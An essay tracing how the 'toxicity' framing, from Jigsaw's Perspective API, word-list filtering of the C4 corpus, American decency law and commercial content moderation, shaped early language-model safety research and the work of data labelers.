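# How the toxicity framing shaped and narrowed early language model safety research

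## What researchers meant by toxicity

In language model research, toxicity means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The definition comes from content moderation, the work of deciding which users' posts an online service keeps, hides or deletes. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, wrote it for Perspective, a free service it launched in 2017 to score comments on news sites and forums. By 2020, researchers were using Perspective to score machine-written text. Between about 2017 and 2022, much of the research on the harms of language models treated harm chiefly as offensive text that developers should detect and remove, an approach that can be called the toxicity framing.

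A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this to produce whole paragraphs. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the program's internal numbers to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Nobody reads more than a small fraction of that text beforehand. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training on a smaller, selected set of examples, which pushes the model toward a task or a style. A classifier takes a finished text and returns a label or a number, as a spam filter does with email. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets research groups compare their models. In toxicity research, researchers had a language model write text in response to a benchmark's test items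 and used a classifier to score the text.

### From personal attacks to Perspective

Perspective grew out of concern about harassment. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), which draws on interviews and Jigsaw's own documents, traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women targeted by Gamergate, a campaign of coordinated abuse around video games. The group left convinced that abuse silences people. It was also encouraged by the game League of Legends, where 92% of players changed their behavior after automated warnings about sexist or abusive remarks.

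The technical groundwork came from Wikipedia, whose editors argue over articles on public talk pages. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) set out to measure how common personal attacks were on those pages. Wulczyn worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and the other two worked at Jigsaw. People could not read all 63 million comments, so the researchers paid online workers to judge about 116,000 of them. At least ten workers answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" for each comment. In a random sample, 0.9% of comments were attacks by majority vote. That was too few to train a classifier well, so the researchers added comments that users blocked for personal attacks had made around the time of their block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. The classifier trained on these judgments could score the entire archive about as well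 as a panel of three workers.

Two of their choices lasted. They kept the raters' disagreement, so if seven raters in ten saw an attack, the training label was 0.7 rather than a yes. Classifiers trained this way were better even at predicting the majority's verdict. They also gave the classifier only the text of the comment, without the author's history or the surrounding conversation, so that anyone could test it by typing in examples and it could work outside Wikipedia. Needing only text also made this kind of classifier easier to apply to a machine's output a few years later.

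Google and Jigsaw opened Perspective to publishers in February 2017. Nieman Lab's *this tool from google parent alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017) listed The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia as the organizations testing it. Google's launch post, *When computers learn to swear*, addressed publishers who had closed their comment sections because moderation cost too much. A team at the Times was reviewing about 11,000 comments a day by hand, and the paper could open comments on only about a tenth of its articles. The research group's web page, Conversation AI, advised against using the scores to moderate comments automatically because the models made too many errors.

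At launch Jigsaw defined toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make the reader leave the discussion. The wording for raters was a little looser and, Rieder and Skop report, also covered comments "otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave or give up on sharing a view. They also report that raters chose from a four-point scale running from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The service later offered separate scores for insults, profanity, threats, sexually explicit language and attacks on identity, according to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, but toxicity remained the main score. Jigsaw defined toxicity by a comment's effect on the conversation, without considering whether the comment was true or what a reader might do with the information.

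Cj Adams, Perspective's product manager, explained the choice of the word "toxic" in a podcast interview, Community Signal's *Machine Learning by Communities, for Communities*. He favored it because it produced usable data. People asked whether a comment is offensive may object to its topic or opinion, but when asked whether it is toxic, they tend to judge how the writer said it and to agree with one another. Adams called the term "somewhat nebulous" and considered that an advantage for labeling, though he thought it a terrible word to show to users. Agreement was still limited on the related question of personal attacks, where Wulczyn and his co-authors measured it at 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which was typical of such studies.

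### How a comment becomes a score

Suppose the training set includes this comment from under a news article: "Only a fool would believe this. Go away." If seven of its ten raters call it toxic, its label is 0.7.

The simplest kind of classifier in *Ex Machina*, logistic regression, cuts a text into fragments and gives each fragment a weight. Fragments that turn up mostly in comments people disliked get positive weights. With made-up numbers, let the starting value be −3.0, let "fool" add 2.6 and "go away" add 1.45, and let the remaining words add nothing. The sum, z, is 1.05. A standard formula squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1:

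score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.05)) ≈ 0.74

In training, the program compares its score of 0.74 with the label 0.7 and shifts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. It does the same for every other comment, many times. The weights are then fixed, and the program uses them to score a new comment containing "fool" that no person has rated.

The best versions in the study used fragments a few characters long, which cope better with misspelled insults. Jigsaw later moved to neural networks that represent each word by numbers learned from the words that appear near it in other texts. In both approaches, a text scores higher the more it resembles comments that people had called toxic. A programmer sends in text and gets back a score, which is low for the friendly greeting in Google's tutorial, *Get started with Perspective API*.

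According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 because eight in ten readers would find it toxic. On that reading, the score reflects how many readers would find a comment toxic, though it is easy to mistake for a measure of how bad the comment is. A mild insult that everyone recognizes as rude can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that only some readers notice.

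### Why language model researchers took it up

By 2019 language models could write fluent paragraphs, some of them vile. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. In one experiment, each model wrote short passages with no prompt except the marker that opens a text. For all five, the expected worst toxicity score among 100 passages was above 0.5, and for most it passed 0.9 within 1,000 passages. The toxicity probably came from the pretraining text. In GPT-2's pretraining text, 4.3% of documents scored 0.5 or higher, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities.

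Judging a model by the worst of 100 passages is a harsh test, and typical output was much milder. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), on DeepMind's model Gopher, found that unprompted text had low toxicity, which did not increase with model size. Both results can hold because abuse can be rare in any single passage and still be close to certain to appear somewhere in the millions of passages that a public product generates. A developer hoping to release such a product therefore had reason to care about even rare abuse.

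Researchers needed an automatic way to label text because there was too much for people to read. Gehman and colleagues scored at least 80 gigabytes of it with Perspective, which was already in wide commercial use. When they checked the tool against their own judgment, they agreed with it on 88% of 100 human-written documents and 80% of 100 passages by GPT-2, a kind of text it had not been designed for. They called a prompt toxic if it scored above 0.5. Publishers that warn commenters before posting usually use a threshold of around 0.9, according to Adams. The invented comment above scored 0.74, so it would have counted as toxic in the research, but its writer would have received no warning at the newspaper.

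Cost also mattered. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) noted that human labeling is expensive and can do lasting psychological harm to labelers, while automatic scoring is cheap. Their paper was about a flaw in automatic scoring, which was that Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective changed the scores of old texts. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, written ahead of the service's closure on December 31, 2026, add that Perspective returned scores in a tenth of a second, needed no preparation of the text and benefited from the reputations of Google and Wikimedia. Once some groups had used Perspective, others had a reason to use it too, since otherwise their results would not be comparable. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), for example, chose Perspective over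 newer and stronger detectors because other researchers had already studied its limitations so thoroughly.

The meaning of "toxicity" became looser over time. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* used it as an umbrella term for hate speech, violent speech and abusive language, but measured it with a score built on Jigsaw's narrower question about rude comments. The setting also changed, since a model completing half a sentence in a test has no partner who might leave the discussion. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering on Perspective, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that her team had been thinking about people talking to each other, and that Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others began using Perspective on language models later.

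### Three claims and a rival account

Critics of this history make three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The inheritance claim is that the idea of toxicity brought older notions of indecency and dirt into the field. The narrowing claim is that it restricted what researchers studied. The shift claim is that the field's priorities changed because researchers later paid attention to honesty (a model's not asserting what it represents as false), misuse by people with harmful aims, and models acting through tools and websites. On a rival account, toxicity was a real harm, the focus on it suited the models of the time, and it was never the whole of safety research.

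Similar wording alone does not prove the inheritance claim, though the vocabulary suggests it. Researchers "detoxify" models and "clean" data, and Jigsaw's partnership with the Wikimedia Foundation was called WikiDetox (Qu, Thain and Hua, 2019). But "toxic" was an everyday word for unpleasant people and workplaces, and Wikipedia's editors were already complaining of toxic discussions when the research on personal attacks began. Better evidence would be a legal definition that reappears in a platform's rules, a list of banned words that passes from a company into research code, or testimony from designers about the precedents they used. The evidence on Perspective's origins points mostly to other sources. Wulczyn and colleagues name spam detection and sentiment analysis, the automatic sorting of favorable from unfavorable text, as their technical forerunners, and they took their standard from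 Wikipedia's policy against personal attacks. The claim could still hold through the raters, who supplied the judgments and drew on whatever they had learned about decent speech.

The claim that the toxicity framing narrowed safety research is hard to test without knowing how much of that research focused on toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, of which 29 used it to filter pretraining text and 61 to test language models. Those numbers are substantial, but they come from a search for papers about Perspective, so they don't show what share of all safety research these papers made up. Better evidence would be a comparison between the dangers that papers of the period named and the ones they measured, or experiments in which a model that shows no toxicity when tested still gives harmful help. Work by Gehman and colleagues illustrates how mixed the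 evidence can be. They found that at least 272,000 of the documents they traced in GPT-2's training text came from news sites of low or mixed reliability, and they joined calls for better release policies in view of misuse, but the measure they gave other researchers was of toxicity.

The claim that safety research shifted away from toxicity depends mostly on dates. New tests for honesty or hacking would support it if companies began using them to decide which models to release, and if the people responsible said that toxicity scores had missed something. The claim is weaker if work on such tests was well under way before 2022, or if toxicity testing continued alongside it, because the field would then have expanded rather than changed direction.

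The rival account has good evidence that the harm was real. Wulczyn and colleagues cite a Wikimedia survey in which 54% of people who had been harassed said they participated less in the project where it happened. The models of 2019 and 2020 mostly wrote text for people to read, so offensive text was an obvious concern. Perspective's makers also did not present it as a general test of safety. When asked about false information, Vasserman called it a harder problem and "not what we've solved for in the past". The rival account would be weaker if researchers in those years had seen other serious harms from the same models and neglected them because a score was already available for toxicity. It is compatible with the inheritance claim, since a term with a dubious origin can still describe a real harm.

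## Decency law, platform rules and word lists

If older ideas of indecency reached language model research, they probably came through law, platform rules or lists of banned words, all of which leave written records. A link between two of these settings counts as documented if a text or list passed from one to the other, or if the people involved said where they got it. It counts as plausible if the wording matches and the later group had good reason to know the earlier source, and as an analogy if the ideas are merely similar.

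### American decency law

On an afternoon in October 1973, a New York radio station owned by the Pacifica Foundation played "Filthy Words", a 12-minute monologue in which the comedian George Carlin listed and repeated the words nobody could say on the air. A man who had heard it while driving with his young son complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters. The FCC found the broadcast indecent but imposed no penalty, and the Supreme Court upheld the finding in FCC v. Pacifica (1978). In American law, obscene material must appeal to a "prurient", or unhealthy sexual, interest, but the Court held that indecent material need not. It wrote that the normal definition of "indecent" "merely refers to nonconformance with accepted standards of morality" (opinion reproduced by FindLaw).

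The Court treated broadcasting differently from print because broadcasts reach people in their homes, where they have a right to be left alone, and reach children too young to read. It kept its holding narrow and relied on the law of nuisance, quoting an older description of a nuisance as "a right thing in the wrong place", such as a pig in the parlor instead of the farmyard. The time of day, the audience and the rest of the program all mattered. The FCC said it wanted to move such language to hours when children were unlikely to be listening, rather than ban it.

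Congress extended these ideas to the internet in the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The Act made it a crime to send indecent messages to minors or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Its definition of such material repeated, almost word for word, the FCC's phrase about sexual or excretory activities and organs from the Pacifica case, so this link is documented. In 1997, in Reno v. ACLU, the Supreme Court struck down both prohibitions as they applied to indecent speech. The Court distinguished Pacifica because the FCC's order had concerned when a program was broadcast and carried no criminal penalty, and because internet users seldom come across such material by accident.

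Section 230, which was part of the same Act, survived. Its clause (c)(2) protects an online service from civil liability when, in good faith, it restricts material that it considers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. A forum can therefore delete swearing, nudity or insults without having to prove in court that they were unlawful, though the clause doesn't require it to remove anything. The words "otherwise objectionable" make the permission very broad, but in Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes (2019), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a company accused of blocking a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons.

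The first four adjectives in Section 230's list are much older than the internet. The law against mailing obscenity covers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, indecent, filthy or vile" material, as quoted in Justia's copy of the Pacifica opinion. A 1968 law against abusive telephone calls used "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy", in the same order as Section 230. The wording's history is therefore documented, but part of it lies in a law meant to protect people from harassment. Automatic screening for bad words is also older than Section 230. Congress wrote the clause largely in response to a 1995 case, Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy, in which a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because the service used software to screen posts for offensive language.

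The link from Section 230 to toxicity research is plausible at best. The clause gave American companies room to write their own rules, and Jigsaw built Perspective for the people who enforce such rules. But Jigsaw's definition of toxicity ("rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable") shares none of the statute's adjectives. The connection with Pacifica is even weaker, because the Court's test depended on the time of day, the audience and the program, while Perspective's classifiers received only the text of a comment.

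Platforms may also have taken a phrase from obscenity law. Padgett (2021), in *Dirty Pictures*, traces the American tests for obscenity back to a nineteenth-century British test of whether material tended to corrupt people open to immoral influence. Under the current test, from Miller v. California (1973), jurors consider how "the average person, applying contemporary community standards" would judge the material. Padgett argues that online services brought this idea into their own rules, and Facebook calls its rules Community Standards. The link is plausible, but the phrase changed meaning, since jurors apply the standard in court and company staff write it for a platform.

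Padgett's main case also shows how much platform rules could change while obscenity law stayed the same. In December 2018 the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content, including "female-presenting nipples", and used an algorithm to find it. Tumblr cited Apple's removal of its app over child sexual abuse images, but many users suspected that the real cause was a new law making platforms liable for sex trafficking.

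### Dirt as matter out of place

Scholars who connect toxicity with dirt usually rely on the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt in *Purity and Danger* (1966) as matter out of place. She argued that nothing is dirty in itself. Shoes are not, for example, but it is dirty to put them on the dining table. People call something dirty when it violates their scheme for where things belong, which makes dirt, in a line Padgett quotes, "the by-product of a systematic ordering and classification of matter". Douglas also saw cleaning as a positive act, because it restores that order. The Supreme Court's pig in the parlor is nearly the same idea, but the Court took it from a 1926 zoning case.

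Castelle, in *The Linguistic Ideologies of Deep Abusive Language Classification* (2018), applied Douglas's ideas to the research on Wikipedia comments. He argued that when Wulczyn and colleagues adopted the word "toxic", they turned a feeling, hate, into something like environmental contamination. Judging hate requires considering what the speaker believed or intended, whereas contamination can be found in a water sample without knowing who put it there. Castelle saw the word as a subtle move away from looking for meaning in the speaker's mind, and it suits a classifier that receives only text. But his evidence is the researchers' choice of a word that Wikipedia's editors were already using, so his argument is an analogy and doesn't show where the researchers got their idea.

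Zeerak Talat's doctoral thesis, *It ain’t all good* (published as Khan, 2021), develops the comparison at length. Khan describes moderation as a filter that keeps an online space sanitized, and asks whom it is kept sanitized for. If no language is dirty in itself, somebody has to decide what is out of place, and speakers and readers may disagree. The n-word, for example, can be a slur or a term of solidarity among Black speakers. If annotators label the word as a slur, a classifier trained on their labels applies that judgment to everyone. Khan concludes that moderation systems can fail to protect marginalized people from abuse while removing too much of what they write.

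Khan also reports that people labeling data for Perspective rated comments on a scale from "Very toxic" to "Very healthy". The scale ended at "not toxic" in the version that Rieder and Skop describe. At least one version of the labeling task thus used the hygiene metaphor, in which unwanted language is dirt, poison or disease, although "healthy" is a medical word and has little to do with indecency.

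The thesis compares Perspective with Opt Out, a browser extension launched in March 2020 that detects misogyny in a user's social media feed and lets the user choose how to handle it. Its developers trained it on several datasets with competing definitions of misogyny, which made its results less consistent. They wanted to protect women from harassment, yet Khan's analysis in terms of dirt fits their tool as readily as it fits Perspective. This is a problem for anyone who uses Douglas to support the inheritance claim. Padgett mentions that anthropologists have studied the sorting of signal from noise and spam from wanted email in a similar way. If Douglas's account fits every filter, its fit with a toxicity filter can't show that the filter came from ideas about indecency. The account is better at explaining why two communities can disagree about a word when neither has misunderstood it.

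*NLP as language ideology* (Chronis, 2026) describes a rather different ancestor of the toxicity framing. It finds that industry writing defines toxic language through oppositions, contrasting the civil, healthy and rational with the toxic, unhealthy and emotional. Another opposition is between the referential part of language (what a sentence reports) and the indexical part (what it signals about the speaker and the situation). Chronis examined a dataset for "detoxifying" text that aimed to preserve what a sentence reports, at the expense of its poetic, expressive and social functions. In an invented example, a tenant's sentence "they've left us to freeze in this damn building" might become "the building has no heating", which keeps the complaint but loses the anger and the sense of "us".

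Chronis argues that the category of toxicity assumes an ideal speaker who debates rationally in a regulated public sphere, and that it may reinforce norms of white maleness. This suggests that the category draws more on ideals of civil debate than on decency law. The word "unreasonable" in Jigsaw's definition supports this reading, since it describes a fault in a debater and does not appear in the decency statutes.

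### A word list from stock photography

The best-documented chain starts with the stock image company Shutterstock. It used its public *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) to keep words out of its recommendations and autocomplete suggestions. Users had submitted billions of keywords for its images, and some were embarrassing. The company chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It called the answers subjective, invited additions and recommended the list for spicing up a game of Scrabble. The list had versions in more than two dozen languages, including Klingon. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), a study of language model vocabularies, used a copy containing 403 words.

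Other software companies had similar lists. Microsoft Word's spell-checker had one called "Words which should neither be flagged nor suggested", according to Longreads' *why autocorrect doesnt correct obscene words* (2014). Microsoft wanted neither to seem priggish nor to recommend the correct spelling of an obscenity. Slate (2013) reported that Google excluded suggestions that promoted violence from its autocomplete. In all these cases, people could still type what the company declined to suggest.

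Google researchers later applied Shutterstock's list much more harshly. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how they built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from an archive of web pages collected in April 2019. They removed every page that contained any word on the list, so a long article on public health could be lost for using the word "sex" once. Their reason was that offensive language, like placeholder text and computer code, was unlikely to help a model with tasks such as translation and answering questions. Another rule removed any page with a curly bracket, since curly brackets are common in code but rare in ordinary writing.

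The list's transfer is documented because the researchers named and linked to it. Using it applied a company's judgment of what is dirty or obscene to the training data of large language models, including Google's T5, even though the stated reason for using it was unrelated to decency.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the word list. C4 had 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), while the version without the list had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that remained.

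A rule that removes any document containing a listed word tends to remove long documents more often than short ones. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and listed words turn up at random, a page of n words is kept with probability 0.9999^n, which is 96% for 400 words and 67% for 4,000.

To find out what had gone, the researchers grouped 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. The researchers also searched for terms related to gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

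PMI = log [ P(term and removal) / (P(term) × P(removal)) ]

A value above zero means that documents mentioning a term were removed more often than chance would predict. Terms for sexual orientation had the highest values. The researchers then read a sample of 50 documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sample was therefore material the filter was supposed to catch, but the rest included pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

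The differences between dialects were larger. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of those in other varieties. Dodge and colleagues could not determine who had written each document and thought it ethically questionable to try, so they assigned each one to its most probable dialect, using a model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and census data on race and ethnicity.

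A model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages, so the exact rates are uncertain. Only 0.07% of the documents in C4 were in African American English, and restoring the 42% that the list removed would raise the share to about 0.11%, so the list was not the main reason the share was so low. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on the corpus to perform poorly on text by and about minorities, but they did not test this by training models with and without the list. They recommended against using blocklists to filter web text.

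The connection between Shutterstock's list and decency law is much less certain. One open-source profanity filter, described on Ecosyste.ms, cites both an article on Carlin's "seven dirty words" and Shutterstock's list as resources. IFTAS, which supports volunteer moderators, offers the list alongside a guide to offensive language from Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator. Programmers and moderators evidently used broadcasting standards and word lists together, which makes a connection plausible but does not show that anyone at Shutterstock consulted the law.

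The filtering of another web corpus, OSCAR, has a documented connection to child protection. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes an adult-content filter built on a blocklist of about 3.7 million entries, a type of list that schools usually use to control internet access. Simple word filters remained in use after the criticism of C4. *Fietje* (2024), on a Dutch model, describes dropping every document that contained a listed word, though it acknowledges that some of the words have harmless uses, such as "zak", which can mean "bag".

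Companies also applied word lists to the output of models. The text adventure game AI Dungeon replaced 114 profane words in GPT-2's output with asterisks unless the player turned the filter off, according to *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023). GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had a list of 1,170 words. In NYU's *Banned*, the computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt says some of the list's entries seem meant more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users. Shutterstock seems to have had the same motive when it asked what a company would want to suggest.

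### From platform rules to moderation models

In 2018, Jigsaw ran a public competition to predict six labels for Wikipedia comments, covering both indecency and injury: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. To compare the competition's dataset with two others, Castelle merged all six labels into a single "offensive" category, which put swear words and death threats under the same label. He noted that this common practice hides the differences between the original labels.

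*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov et al., 2022) describes OpenAI's content moderation classifier, which has separate categories for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The following year Meta released Llama Guard, a guard model (a language model that checks the requests sent to another model and the answers it gives). The table compares both systems' categories with earlier ones.

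| | Section 230(c)(2), 1996 | Jigsaw's labels, 2018 | Facebook's rules, 2018 | OpenAI's classifier, 2022 | Llama Guard, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual material | obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy | obscene | nudity and sexual activity | sexual content | sexual content |
| Hatred of groups | none | identity hate | hate speech | hate | violence and hate |
| Attacks on individuals | harassing | insult, threat | bullying, harassment | harassment | none |
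| Violence | excessively violent | threat | threats, graphic violence | violence | violence and hate |
| Self-harm | none | none | suicide and self-injury | self-harm | suicide and self-harm |
| Weapons, drugs and crime | none | none | regulated goods, promoting crime | none | weapons, drugs, criminal planning |

OpenAI's categories resemble Facebook's more than they resemble Jigsaw's or the statute's. Self-harm, for example, has no obvious source in decency law. Markov and colleagues built their classifier for moderation and compared it with Perspective, so they knew of work in that field. They may plausibly have taken their categories from platform rules too, but two companies worried about the same harms might well have arrived at similar categories separately.

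The case that safety categories were inherited from older decency standards is strongest for sexual content. Unlike a racist threat, a sex scene about consenting adults may harm nobody, so a company that restricts it is applying a standard of propriety, the demands of its business customers, or both. OpenAI's public documentation defines the category as content meant to arouse sexual excitement, and excludes sex education. That definition is close to the courts' idea of prurient interest, but it is much narrower than Shutterstock's list and would not cover the article on public health. Neither OpenAI's classifier nor Llama Guard has a category for swearing as such.

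Llama Guard's categories for weapons, drugs and crime concern what someone might do with an answer, even if the model words it politely. In 2024 Meta replaced Llama Guard's categories with a longer set based on work by the industry consortium MLCommons. The new set kept sexual content and added categories such as privacy and intellectual property.

### Research that began with injury

Much of the work on abusive language grew out of concern about harm to people and owed little to concern about indecency. Castelle, following the philosopher Alexander Brown, traces the term "hate speech" to a 1988 conference paper by the legal scholar Mari Matsuda. On Castelle's reading, Matsuda held that some words are violent acts, so the state could regulate them without violating the principle of free speech. She was writing about racist speech and its effects on the people it targets. Jigsaw also started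 from harm to people, in its case the abuse of women during Gamergate.

The early datasets show the influence of research on racism and harassment more directly than that of decency law. Talat and Hovy's *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016) took its criteria for labeling about 16,000 tweets from critical race theory, a body of scholarship on how law and institutions sustain racism. The criteria included attacking a minority and trying to silence one. Davidson and colleagues' *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) labeled hateful and merely offensive tweets separately, so that profanity alone would not make a tweet hateful. Talat and colleagues published a typology the same year, summarized by Castelle, that classifies abuse by whether it is aimed at an individual or a group and whether it is explicit or implicit, since implicit abuse can be polite.

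Concerns about decency and hate speech did mix. Castelle notes that Nobata and colleagues (2016) used "abusive language" as a term for hate speech, derogatory language and profanity together. A researcher who wanted to detect racism and had no view about decency could thus end up with training data in which swearing was also labeled abusive.

Makers of word lists disagreed about what they were trying to prevent. The programmer Darius Kazemi wrote WordFilter, a small module for text generators. He did not consider vulgarity offensive in itself, so he left out common sexual verbs and words for excrement. He included slurs based on race, gender and sexual orientation, along with words such as "lunatic" that can demean people with mental illness. Like Shutterstock's list, WordFilter could not recognize context, so either would have flagged a slur quoted in order to condemn it. WordFilter also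 matched parts of words, so it blocked "snigger" and the name of the English town of Scunthorpe.

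## What moderators and data workers reported

Moderators and data workers, the people who label text and images for training software, have described in interviews, a documentary film and surveys how they understood the terms they used at work. Statutes and word lists show which terms passed from one setting to another, but little about how people understood them. The workers' accounts also show that some of the same firms and staff worked first on social media and later on language models.

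### What volunteers meant by "toxic"

Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie (2023), in *Health and toxicity in content moderation*, traced the metaphor of health and toxicity through its history in political economy, its use by cultural elites over two decades, and its everyday use by volunteers who moderate Facebook groups. Their evidence on the volunteers came from interviews in an ethnographic study. Gibson (2022), in *My other job*, a doctoral thesis on volunteer moderators, combined 41 in-depth interviews with sessions watching moderators over their shoulders.

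In *Examining the Use of the Words “Health” and “Toxicity” in Content Moderation*, a summary of the research, Iyer (2024) notes that Facebook lets volunteer moderators ban users and delete posts but doesn't train them in how to decide. The moderators had no consistent definition of "toxic" and could apply it to one exchange, a user or a whole group. A moderator from Mexico associated the word with masculinity, and another knew it only from talk about romantic relationships. Some worked largely by intuition. "I cannot explain why this happens," one said, adding that there were posts "that we just know will go bad".

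The Facebook volunteers meant different things by "toxic", which seems to conflict with the view of Perspective's product manager, Cj Adams, that people tend to agree about what is toxic. Iyer treats this variety as a problem for Jigsaw's classifier, which looks more objective than the judgments behind it. But Jigsaw gave its raters a written definition and the volunteers had none, so the interviews with the volunteers don't show how much the raters disagreed.

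Gibson and colleagues focus more on how the word helps the people who use it. When a volunteer deletes a post because it seems bad for the group, members can dispute that judgment, but calling the post toxic makes the deletion sound like a diagnosis. The metaphor lets moderators speak of "diagnosis and care rather than policing", in a line Iyer quotes, and makes their decisions seem more rigorous than they may be. It also suits platforms, because a company that diagnoses toxicity among its users looks like a doctor, and people are less likely to ask whether it helped cause the trouble.

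The interviews support this argument's claims about moderators better than its claims about platforms, because volunteer moderators can explain their own choice of words but know little about Facebook's motives. The argument also weakens the case that decency law was an influence. If the argument is right, language model researchers took from moderation a habit of presenting judgments as measurements, which they could pick up without any views about indecency.

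### Clearing dirt in Manila

The hygiene metaphor appears more directly in *The Cleaners*, a 2018 documentary about commercial content moderation. Six minutes in, an unnamed moderator says the main goal of the job is "to clean up the dirt", according to *No insides on the outsides*, a Discard Studies essay on the film. In another scene, a young Filipino woman who has decided to quit walks through littered streets in Manila. A parent had often warned her that she would end up as a trash picker if she didn't work hard. The essay suggests that she might now prefer that work, after the harm moderation has done her.

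An essay in Discard Studies applies Mary Douglas's idea that any system of order produces dirt to content moderation, and traces where the dirt goes. Deleting a video hides it from a platform's users, but the moderator who watched it may remember it for years. The essay compares moderators' minds to landfills, which hold waste out of sight and eventually leak. Employers offered counseling only while moderators kept their jobs, so those who left had to cope with the lasting harm without it.

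The essay also describes moderation as mostly a matter of applying rules. Around 2012, Facebook's guidelines filled one page and told moderators to remove whatever made them feel bad, but they later grew to at least 50 pages. Moderators typically had to match their quality managers' decisions 98% of the time, and they lost marks for deleting the right post for the wrong reason. A moderator would therefore spend much of the day guessing what a manager would decide. According to the film, the target was 25,000 images a shift, or little more than a second each, though Facebook has said it sets no quotas.

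The line about dirt shows how one worker summed up the purpose of the job. The filmmakers used the comparison for their title, but the film can't show how common it was among moderators. It also doesn't show that the people who wrote the rules, or the researchers who later built language models, thought the same way.

### From Facebook posts to ChatGPT

The best-known link between content moderation and data labeling is Sama, a San Francisco firm that employs data workers in East Africa and India. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Facebook hired the firm, then called Samasource, in early 2019 to moderate posts from sub-Saharan Africa. Sama recruited moderators in several countries and moved them to Kenya. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending Sama text to label.

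*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a Time investigation, drew on interviews with four of the workers, who spoke anonymously, and hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. OpenAI signed three contracts for the work, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers worked in three teams, covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They read and labeled passages of about 100 to more than 1,000 words, some of which graphically described child abuse, torture or suicide. OpenAI confirmed that the work contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it built into ChatGPT, and to its efforts to remove such content from training data.

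Sama disputed the reported workload and pay. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the number was 70. Perrigo calculated take-home pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour, while Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its other costs. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

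All four workers said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of bestiality committed in front of a child, and called the work "torture". They said the counseling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups, and OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse material without penalty.

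Sama ended the contracts eight months early. It said it did so because OpenAI had asked for illegal images in a separate pilot project, a request OpenAI called a miscommunication. Managers told workers the reason was Time's exposé of Sama's Facebook moderation, published that February. The cancellation spared the workers further exposure, but most of them lost a monthly bonus of about $70, and some lost their jobs. Sama later gave up its $3.9 million Facebook contract.

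Abdelkadir and colleagues write that Kenyan moderators later screened text for ChatGPT. Perrigo, whom they cite, shows that one firm, Sama, did both Facebook moderation and the ChatGPT work, but not that individual workers moved from one to the other. Either way, both jobs raised the same sort of question about ambiguous material. One Sama worker on the ChatGPT project had to label a story from an erotica site that began with a rape and later described the victim as responding willingly. She asked OpenAI whether it counted as sexual violence, and the documents record no answer.

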